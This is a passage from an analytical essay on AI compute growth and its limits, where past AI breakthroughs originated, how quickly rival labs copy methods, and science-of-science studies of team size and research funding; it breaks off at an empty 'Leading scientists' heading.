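In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI expected growth in the labs' compute to slow because big projects take longer to build and investors hesitate to pay for them all at once. It estimated how long a lab waits for compute at different levels of investment:

| What the lab needs | Approximate investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
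| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors unsure of the returns prefer to see how each generation of models sells before paying for the next, so longer waits also delay every later investment decision. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster, due around 2030 on the existing trend, would slip to about 2035.

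The waits can be shortened. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes a year or two, and companies can apply for permits before they have all the money. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be smaller than its main estimate. Its argument also depends on investors waiting for results, though they don't have to.

Investment figures from late 2026 show no slowdown yet. The five big technology companies' investment grew 2.2-fold in the year to the third quarter, which happens to match the yearly growth in OpenAI's compute that Epoch AI used as its starting point. Anthropic's long-term commitments also don't look like cautious, step-by-step expansion. Signed contracts don't guarantee that the chips will arrive on time, but they show that companies will commit money years before they know the returns.

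This pace can't last long, though. If investment keeps growing 2.2-fold a year and the economy grows 5 per cent a year in money terms, the five companies' spending will rise from 2.3 per cent of US gross domestic product in the first nine months of 2026 to about 5 per cent in 2027, 10 per cent in 2028 and 20 per cent in 2029. The comparison is loose because some of the spending is abroad, but limits on financing alone would probably slow the growth in spending within a few years unless AI itself made the economy grow much faster.

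Electricity could slow compute growth sooner in some places. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build, and data centres also face local opposition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites figures from The Economist showing that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The $85 billion is a little over a third of what the five companies invested in one quarter, so opposition has so far been only a minor limit.

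When a lab's total compute starts to grow more slowly, the slowdown may not be obvious from its models at first. Epoch AI expects that labs could keep enlarging training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for those runs. If labs didn't take those chips from serving customers, they would take them from experiments, so a lab could keep scaling for a while by cutting its research into alternatives to scaling.

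### What slower growth would cost

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to estimate how much AI progress would be lost if compute growth slowed. They used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while OpenAI's compute for research and development also grew at a steady rate.

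Their model has two steps. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency in turn follows the Jones equation, with experimental compute as the only research input. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the long-run growth of the horizon is:

growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute, and λ/β is the return to research. The estimate of γ, about 0.45, comes from comparing models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. With a return to research of 1, each extra 1 per cent of compute lengthens the horizon by 0.45 per cent directly and eventually by another 0.45 per cent through better algorithms. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth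 of the horizon, because algorithmic progress slows along with the growth in training compute.

They applied this to a spending projection OpenAI had made by September 2025, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this projection, AI systems reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems have to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The delay is more informative than the dates, which depend on a trend that ended in 2025. The strong investment of 2026 is consistent with the projection, in which growth doesn't slow until about 2028.

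The assumption that only compute produces ideas makes the result look stronger than it is, because it rules out people or AI systems keeping progress going on a fixed number of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the equation and let their number keep growing at OpenAI's past rate, halving compute growth still reduced growth in the horizon by about 45 per cent, down from 50 per cent. But that version assumes that researchers and chips can partly replace each other, with a σ of 1, and it leaves out AI researchers. A large rise in useful research by AI systems would shorten the delay.

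Falling returns would make the delay longer. The largest models in the two families did slightly worse than a straight line predicted. When the researchers allowed γ to fall with scale, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Two model families are weak evidence for either version, so the forecast is best read as a warning that a compute slowdown could delay progress by years. In that case, Alexander's "few months of confusion" would be too short, even if the labs had plenty of proposals to try.

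### What a bigger budget is worth

Slower growth in compute would also affect the gap between rich and poor developers. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) summarises *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a paper by Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson. The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, and eventually the gap closes.

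The table reproduces the effect with the Chinchilla formula. The assumptions are that $1,000 initially buys 10^20 operations, hardware performance doubles every two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. Loss is measured above its theoretical floor.

| Years | Richer developer's spending, relative to the other | Loss with fixed budget | Loss with growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
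| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 47 times | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 605 times | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 366,000 times | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If the richer developer's budget stopped growing after five years, the gap would shrink by about 19 per cent a year from then on. The leaders' advantage in pretraining would therefore shrink faster if compute growth slowed than if spending kept growing.

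But a small gap in loss can mean a large gap in ability. OpenAI expects small improvements near the loss floor to bring large gains in intelligence. On the time-horizon measure, with γ at 0.45, a developer whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year would multiply its lead over one with a fixed budget by 1.8 every year, so the two would not converge. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy brief also makes an exception for competitive settings, where a slight advantage can decide the outcome, and for models that learn from artificial or specially chosen data instead of imitating human text.

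The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help every budget equally, which conflicts with Gundlach's own experiments. If the developer with $1,000 gained only 1.3-fold a year, the rate found for the smallest runs, the gap after ten years would be about 0.34 instead of 0.09. A run of 10^20 operations is larger than those runs, so the gap should lie between these two figures.

Even full convergence between richer and poorer developers would be weak evidence about who makes discoveries. In the model, the poorer developer catches up because it receives every new algorithm as soon as the richer one does, without paying for the research. Somebody still has to do that research, and the experiments may need a frontier lab's budget. Convergence would make discoveries less profitable for the lab that paid for them, since cheaper rivals could soon offer something nearly as good. The lab would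 have less reason to fund research unless it could keep its methods secret or earn enough before others copied them.

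## Where past AI breakthroughs came from

Past breakthroughs give some idea of who is likely to make the next ones. The table covers eight well-known cases. Its compute column compares the original experiments with the largest training runs of the time or, for translation, with the closest rival.

| Breakthrough | Origin and number of authors | Compute | Main earlier ideas | Who built it at scale |
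|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | University of Toronto, 3 | Similar to the largest | Convolutional networks | Google and other technology companies |
| Neural attention for translation, 2014 | University of Montreal, 3 | One chip against a rival's eight | Recurrent networks that encode and decode sentences | Google, 2016 |
| Diffusion image models, 2015–2020 | Stanford and Berkeley, 4 and later 3 | Under a hundredth | Methods from thermodynamics | OpenAI, Google and Stability AI, 2022 |
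| Transformer, 2017 | Google, 8 | Under a thousandth | Attention | Google and OpenAI, from 2018 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind, 6 | A tiny fraction | Academic work on training agents with human ratings | OpenAI, 2022 |
| Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI, 10 and 31 | Similar to the largest | Transformer, pretraining on text | OpenAI |
| o1, 2024 | OpenAI, 21 "foundational" and 47 "core" contributors | Probably similar to the largest | Chain of thought, reinforcement learning | OpenAI |
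| DeepSeek's attention and reinforcement-learning methods, 2024 | DeepSeek, 11 for the reinforcement-learning method | Under a hundredth for attention | Google's multi-query attention, OpenAI's PPO | DeepSeek |

Three of the eight ideas came from universities, four from companies that were rich or soon would be, and one from a Chinese company with far less compute than the American labs. In every case, a company built the large system that people ended up using.

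### Ideas from universities

AlexNet, an image-recognition network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on two gaming graphics cards. Training still took roughly as many operations as a well-known Google experiment that year, which used 16,000 processor cores. Two cards were enough because they did the arithmetic much more cheaply. AlexNet's basic design, the convolutional network, dated from the 1980s, and other academics had collected the labelled photographs it was trained on. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013.

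Attention lets a translation system give more weight to the relevant words of the source sentence as it produces each new word. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio trained their best attention model on one chip for about ten days. A rival system from Google, which Sutskever helped build, used eight chips for about as long. Google put attention into its translation service two years later.

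A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues published the idea in 2015, but the images were poor. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel produced good ones in 2020, using a machine about as powerful as eight high-end chips. The idea had been public for five years by then, but no rich lab had made it work. Scaling up the method did not require a frontier lab either. Stable Diffusion grew out of research at a university in Munich, and Stability AI, a start-up, supplied the compute.

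According to *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), most ideas originated in academia, but more recent advances such as the transformer and GPT came mostly from industry. In the early 2010s, academia accounted for around 65 per cent of the models counted in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024).

### Ideas from rich companies

Eight researchers at Google invented the transformer in 2017, building on the attention method from Montreal. Barnett estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) that all the experiments in the transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, which then held the record for training compute, used thousands of times as many. A good university group could have afforded the transformer experiments, but none ran them.

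Google did not fully exploit its own invention. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) credits Google with the first transformer that only predicted the next token, the design OpenAI used for GPT. OpenAI was then a young company with less compute than Google, and it trained its first GPT in 2018 on eight chips over a month.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas for how a model's loss falls as its size, training data and compute grow. Baidu researchers had found similar regularities in 2017. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, close to the most anyone had used in a training run. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and smaller versions were much worse at this. Of the eight cases, this is the clearest in which a small budget would not have been enough.

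But OpenAI needed an unfashionable opinion as well as chips. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that researchers in the late 2010s were focused on reinforcement learning without human data. He says the GPT approach "kind of flew under the radar" everywhere except OpenAI.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback appeared on the same day as the transformer, 12 June 2017. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a second network learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and its predictions became the agent's reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. The reinforcement-learning stage used less than 2 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain GPT-3, and people preferred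 the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Apart from the cost of pretraining the model it improved, neither the idea nor its first big success required a frontier lab's budget.

The o1 project is better evidence that money helps. OpenAI lists 21 foundational and 47 core contributors to its reasoning research, and well over a hundred people in other roles. Brown told Sequoia that the work took years, that much of it failed, and that OpenAI's leaders kept funding it after the early setbacks. His colleague Hunter Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to make the models better at mathematics, partly with specially built systems. The team succeeded with a simpler method, training a model to think for longer. The model then began to correct its own mistakes and try other approaches, abilities the team had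 been wondering how to build in.

A poorer lab might have stopped before then. But Brown and Lightman told this story to an investor in OpenAI soon after a successful launch, and teams whose projects fail after years of funding seldom get such interviews. Their colleague Ilge Akkaya did describe a bet that went badly. She joined OpenAI to work on robotics, which she had expected to be the way forward, but the work ran into obstacles.

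OpenAI also hired people who had made discoveries elsewhere. Sutskever, a foundational contributor to o1, co-wrote the AlexNet paper. Lukasz Kaiser, one of o1's leaders, co-wrote the transformer paper at Google, and Jason Wei was first author of Google's 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting. A lab that hires such people can combine ideas from several places, even if it did not originate most of them.

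In most of these cases, years passed between the idea and a large system that used it. Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old when AlexNet appeared. Diffusion took seven years from the first paper to popular products, human feedback took five and attention took two. Chain-of-thought prompting came nearly three years before o1. This fits Scott Alexander's view that the next method may already exist as a proposal, but the delays were far longer than his "few months of confusion". Labs would presumably search harder if scaling had stopped, but they would still have to recognise the right proposal, and for years hardly anyone saw the potential of diffusion.

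### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek is the main example of a compute-poor company that produces influential ideas. One of them is multi-head latent attention, published in May 2024, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When a transformer generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and this store becomes very large with long texts. DeepSeek's method keeps a compressed version and reconstructs the rest when needed, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the method used 1.56 × 10^23 operations. That is nearly 4,000 times the figure for the transformer paper, but less than 1 per cent of what Cottier and his co-authors estimate for training GPT-4.

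The company has kept working on the problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that merges the stored entries for several neighbouring tokens into one, then uses only the entries scored as most relevant. If each entry covered eight tokens, a million-token text would need 125,000 entries. The last step uses multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, published at Google in 2019. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a second version of the design in 38 of its 40 layers.

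DeepSeek's other well-known idea is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper with eleven authors, introduced it. The usual method, OpenAI's PPO, trains a value function alongside the model. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores. It improved a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

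Under the definition of a breakthrough used here, both methods are routine efficiency gains. They mainly save memory and compute, which a lab short of chips has the most reason to do. The reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO and released in January 2025 is a stronger case. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from its existing base model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this training used no human examples of reasoning, only automatic checks on the model's answers and their format. R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fixed this by starting with a few thousand readable examples and alternating between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. OpenAI had shown four months earlier that such a model was possible, but DeepSeek had to work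 out its own method, and it published the result.

### The case for compute-rich labs

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by having better ideas. The one reason it saw to think so was that a lab short of chips has to take chances on unusual methods, while a frontier lab loses far more money if an unusual choice ruins a large run. But this difference in risk may be smaller than it looks, because a lab with ten times the budget that loses ten times as much has lost the same share of its money.

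Epoch AI also saw reasons to expect rich labs to have the advantage: experiments take a lot of compute, some of the best methods help large runs most, and rich labs can hire the best people. It added that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. It concluded that labs with little compute were unlikely to find new methods much faster than labs with a lot of it, and that the reverse was more likely.

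In the eight cases, the evidence that compute-rich labs produce breakthroughs is strongest for language models since 2017. It is weaker for AI as a whole, since AlexNet, attention and diffusion came from universities, and the transformer was based on attention. Whether a lab counts as compute-rich also depends on the date. OpenAI was compute-rich by the time it built o1, but it had much less compute than Google when it began the GPT series. OpenAI still built GPT-3 before Google could, which suggests that the lab with the most compute does not always have the advantage.

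The record does not show that compute produced the ideas behind past breakthroughs. Epoch AI concedes in a note that the inventors may not have needed much compute, but still finds it telling that they worked at labs with a lot of it. That is telling, but it may only mean that those labs employed more of the best researchers. If so, a lab can lose its advantage when those researchers leave, and investors in neolabs are counting on this.

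Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with no more hardware than eight H100s. He labels only 7 of the 36 as academic. Of the 6 academic innovations that needed measurable compute, 5 took less than 10^21 operations, compared with 4 of the 21 from industry. Many useful innovations have therefore needed little compute, although companies produced most of the 36.

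This may not continue, because among innovations that needed measurable compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than computing became cheaper. Barnett calculates that on this trend a typical innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would need about a month and cost $1 million to $2 million to rent, at the $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5. Few university groups could pay that for one idea, but a well-funded start-up could pay it many times over.

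These estimates also leave out failed experiments and, often, later tests at larger scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research at the University of Chicago in which the improvements that helped most at scale took the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is a partial exception, since it took little compute to find.

Counts of innovations by company need even more care. Cottier and colleagues traced 26 innovations behind ten large language models and credited 14 to Google, 5 to OpenAI and 3 to Meta. They excluded innovations with only academic authors, such as the Adam optimizer, so their count cannot be used to compare companies with universities. They credited Google with layer normalization, although two of its three inventors worked only at the University of Toronto and the third, Hinton, worked at both. They found that later papers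 credited different predecessors for pre-normalization, and they settled on a single origin. The publications database they used had assigned AlexNet to OpenAI because Sutskever was working there when a journal reprinted the paper in 2017. They corrected the error, which would have changed OpenAI's record considerably.

The choice of cases has a similar bias. People call a method a breakthrough after someone has built an impressive system with it, and that usually takes a large budget, which would explain why a company with money appears in the last column of every row. The table would omit any equally good idea that no company picked up, and it omits the failed projects on which the labs spent most of their exploratory effort. The cases can show that universities, small teams and rich labs are all able to originate breakthroughs, but not how many each group produces per researcher or per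 dollar. The inference about the labs' budgets depends on those rates. The studies of other sciences are more useful for estimating them because researchers there have counted failures as well as successes.

### How fast rivals copy

Once a lab has made a breakthrough, others can often use it without paying the full cost of the research. Economists call this a spillover. Published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs all carry ideas between labs, and sometimes another lab only needs to know that something is possible.

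AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a major contest in November 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, although DeepMind had revealed only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. The full papers on both systems appeared on 15 July 2021. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on one measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90, so the academics had reproduced most but not all of the advance. They trained their system on 64 chips for four weeks. Epoch estimates that this took about half of AlphaFold 2's compute, but the estimate is rough because it depends on how fast the chips ran.

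Rivals followed o1 even faster. OpenAI announced the reasoning model on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released a preview of its own ten weeks later, on 20 November. Alibaba previewed one the same month. Google released its first reasoning model in December, DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1.

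Release dates are a poor measure of how long copying takes. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag would be longer. But Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement, months before it released a reasoning model. DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, and had published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared. Some labs might therefore have reached the same result a little later without OpenAI's example.

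Ideas move in the other direction too. Within about two months of R1's release, researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore and at ByteDance had published improved versions of GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three methods as different ways of handling the standard deviation of a group's scores. Frontier labs can read such papers as easily as anyone else, and they have more chips to apply them with. This is one reason Epoch AI doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Another is that a follower still has to do its own experiments and its own training run, which might take three months.

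A lab that doesn't know how a leading model was made can still train its own model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected answers in at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI thinks may have supplied 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass much of the ability of its R1 model to smaller models. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 79.8. Epoch guesses that distillation probably narrows the gap in efficiency several-fold but doesn't close it.

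### What copying does to the incentive to explore

Fast copying helps progress once a discovery exists, because it then matters little which lab made it. But it also reduces what the discoverer earns. Suppose a project costs $100 million, has a one in ten chance of success and, if it succeeds, brings in an extra $300 million for each month that the lab is the only one with the method. The expected income is $30 million for each month of that lead, so the project breaks even if the lead lasts about three and a third months. The lab can expect to lose about $32 million if its lead lasts ten weeks, the time between o1 and DeepSeek's preview, and to gain about $28 million if it lasts four months and a week, the time between o1 and the full R1.

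Copying probably discourages exploration more than it discourages routine work. When a lab tunes its own training system, outsiders can't easily see what it changed, and the change may not suit their systems anyway. But when a lab releases a new kind of model, every competitor learns which direction works. OpenAI paid for years of failed attempts at reasoning, and its rivals could skip many of them. Each lab therefore has some reason to wait for another to take the risk.

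Several things limit this effect. A lab with far more chips than its followers can apply the new method at a larger scale, so it may stay ahead even after they copy it. Researchers who explore an area also understand others' discoveries there more quickly. And a lab can hide its work. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons, and Brown compared the decision to keeping a model's parameters private. Secrecy protects the income from a discovery, but it also causes labs to duplicate more of each other's work.

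If one lab had most of the customers, it would lose less to copying and could better afford exploratory research. But the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new product replaces some of the monopolist's existing sales. Google had a profitable search business when its researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI, which had no such business to protect, used the invention to build ChatGPT.

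## Studies of concentrated funding and talent in science

Economists and sociologists have counted decades of papers, patents and grants in other sciences, including the many that led nowhere. Histories of AI breakthroughs mostly leave out such failures. Most results from these studies favour dividing research money among many groups, although inventors seem to gain from working near one another. But little of this evidence comes from research as expensive as training frontier models.

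### Small teams and large teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, studied 43 million journal articles, along with US patents and open-source software projects. They wanted to distinguish work that starts a new line of research from work that extends an old one. Citation counts can't do this, so they used the disruption index, which compares how later papers cite a paper and how they cite its references:

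D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If 100 later papers cite a paper, 70 of them cite none of its references, and another 100 papers cite only the references, then *D* is (70 − 30)/(70 + 30 + 100), or 0.2. A score of 1 means that later papers cite the paper and never its references, and a score of −1 means that every later paper that cites it also cites at least one of its references.

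*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published by Wu and colleagues in *Nature* in 2019, covers more than 65 million works. Disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software as teams grew from one person to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes and controlled for the content of each paper.

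The pattern held in 90 per cent of disciplines, but computing was one of the consistent exceptions. The data on papers cover only journals, while computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. The best-known evidence for small teams is therefore weakest in computing, the field that includes AI.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie dispute the finding that larger teams produce less disruptive work. They argue that the index penalises long reference lists. A paper's score falls when later papers cite both it and one of its references, which is more likely when it has more references. Larger teams cite more references, so they score lower even if their work is just as original. In data on 47 million publications, the average score fell steeply until papers had about 30 references and then levelled off near zero. When they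 randomly deleted references until large teams' lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption scores rose with team size.

They also proposed a different measure, which calculates the disruption index against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, average disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It was also much better than the original index at distinguishing prize-winning papers from ordinary ones.

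Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu is the lead author of the original study, so this isn't an independent check, but the reply shows a problem with the new measure. Suppose 100 papers cite a paper, and 90 of them also cite its one famous reference, which has 1,000 citations. Its other nine references are obscure, each cited by ten of those 90 papers and by nobody else. The original index gives the paper −0.08. The new measure averages its scores against each reference, which are −0.08 for the famous one and 0.8 for each obscure one, and gives it 0.71. Almost everyone who cites the paper treats it as an extension of earlier work, but the new measure classes it as highly disruptive.

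The original disruption index gives negative scores to 107 of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, and the new measure gives positive scores to 106 of those 107. But Lin and colleagues got more than half of this improvement by ignoring the original index's minus signs. Prize committees reward important work whether it disrupts earlier research or builds on it, so a measure can identify prize-winners well without identifying disruption well.

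Researchers have not settled whether small teams produce more disruptive work than large ones. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly extends earlier research. This doesn't show that small teams produce more of the highly disruptive work. Huang and Xie mention a 2025 analysis in which the small-team advantage largely disappeared after accounting for reference and citation counts. It is now doubtful that small teams are more disruptive on average, though the claim that large teams do a lot of extending work has held up better.

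Work that extends earlier research can also be a breakthrough. One of Wu and colleagues' main examples is a paper on Bose-Einstein condensation, an unusual state of very cold matter, which helped win the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics. GPT-3 extended the transformer, and an index of this kind might well classify it the same way.

These studies also measure team size by the number of authors, not the size of their employer. Eight people at Google wrote the transformer paper, and a lab with 5,000 employees could run hundreds of teams that size. How free those teams are matters more. John Walsh, quoted in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*, thinks small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. Wu and colleagues found that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest this may be because reviewers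 are cautious or because teams are committed to a plan the funder has approved. Either explanation could apply to a small team inside a frontier lab whose managers want results for the next model.

### Large fields

A field may not replace its main ideas faster when it adds researchers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured how unequally citations were distributed in each subject and year, and how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed. In years when a field published many papers, citations went disproportionately to already famous papers, the ranking changed little, and new papers seldom became highly cited or disrupted existing work.

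Their explanation is that nobody can read everything in a large field, so readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its connection to work they already know. An author with an unfamiliar idea then has trouble getting published, read and cited.

Chu and Evans raise the most serious objection to their own result. They say they cannot rule out that a young field may try many directions, find a good one and then grow because of it, in which case the passage of time would explain both the number of papers and the settled ranking. The part of the result about disruption also depends on a disputed measure.

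AI fits the pattern in some ways, since it is a huge field and most people in it work on the same network design. But a blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), makes an exception for tools that a small lab can easily check for itself, and gives deep learning as an example. AlexNet won a public contest by a wide margin, so nobody had to take its importance on trust. A method that beats the transformer at small scale would probably spread just as quickly. A method that shows its value only after years of work, or only in very large runs, would be harder to check, so the entrenchment that Chu and Evans describe is more of a danger to it.

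### Large grants and small grants

A funder with a fixed budget can give large grants to a few researchers or small grants to many. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the grants of 374 Canadian university researchers with what they published over four years. They modelled a researcher's impact as proportional to the *b*th power of their funding. If *b* is below 1, each extra dollar given to the same person adds less impact than the one before, and many small grants produce more total impact than a few large ones.

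| Measure of impact | *b*, animal biology | *b*, chemistry | *b*, ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

If the number of papers scales with funding to the power *b*, and *b* is 0.40, a biologist with twice the money publishes about 32 per cent more papers, while adding a second biologist with an average grant would double the number. The results for citations are weaker, because none of the three values of *b* is statistically distinguishable from 1, the value at which citations rise in proportion to funding.

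Fortin and Currie compared researchers' best papers, which is the more useful comparison for breakthroughs. They calculated that the best paper of one researcher with a double grant got 14 per cent fewer citations than the best paper from a random pair with half as much each. Luck and talent mattered more than funding, which explained at most 28 per cent of the differences between researchers, so two attempts at an outstanding result were worth more than one better-funded attempt. Researchers whose grants later increased didn't reliably become more productive.

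Other studies mostly agree. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which tested whether larger grants brought better results. Seventeen found no benefit, worse results, or returns that levelled off or diminished above a certain grant size. The other two found benefits but didn't look for such a threshold. One reviewed study, on Scandinavian centres of excellence, found that large grants did less for groups already among the best than for less recognised ones. Adding still more money to the leading AI labs may likewise achieve less than some people expect.

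The funding level at which returns began to diminish varied widely. At one US health institute, output per laboratory fell once funding passed about $750,000, while at another, returns on basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. They note that most of the evidence comes from North America and biomedicine, and that most studies measure performance by papers and citations.

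In a blog post, *Small science for the win?* (2013), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset made the best-known kind of objection, that some questions are expensive to answer and often produce few papers. If funders had divided $13.25 billion among some 3,000 small physics teams that never pooled their resources, none of them would have found the Higgs boson, but the small teams would still have produced more papers per dollar. Clauset does accept one argument for small grants, that reviewers are bad at predicting success, so funders should support many projects.

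A simple model combines his objection with Fortin and Currie's result. Suppose a project has to spend a minimum amount, *m*, before it can produce anything, and its output then rises with the remaining money raised to the power *b*. If *F* is the project's whole budget, output per dollar is highest when

F = m / (1 − b)

The best budget is 1.7 times the minimum using the biologists' *b* of 0.40 for papers, and 4.2 times the minimum using their *b* of 0.76 for citations. Diminishing returns therefore favor projects that are not much larger than they need to be, which may still be large.

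Barnett's trend suggests that the compute for a typical pretraining innovation will cost up to $2 million in 2028. If that is the minimum cost of testing an idea, the best project costs between $3.3 million and $8.3 million. Suppose a lab has $450 million for untried methods, a tenth of what OpenAI spent in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. It could fund between 54 and 135 such projects. If an idea needs a $300 million test, the best project costs at least $500 million, which is more than the lab has. The model's exponents come from Canadian biology, so the exact numbers mean little. But the model shows that the studies of grants carry over to AI only if researchers can test the next breakthrough cheaply.

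A single large lab could follow the same advice by dividing its own budget among many teams, but it would then have to decide who chooses the projects. Times Higher Education reported in 2015 on a study in which larger research groups had diminishing returns because each usually had only one principal investigator, the scientist who leads it. The study's proposed remedy was to hire more principal investigators. A lab that hires 1,000 researchers but lets the same three people set its direction would have a similar problem. James Evans, a co-author of the studies of team size and field size, recommends funding "smaller and largely disconnected efforts", according to the UChicago News article *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*. A company whose teams all share one pool of chips would find that hard to do.

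### Leading scientists

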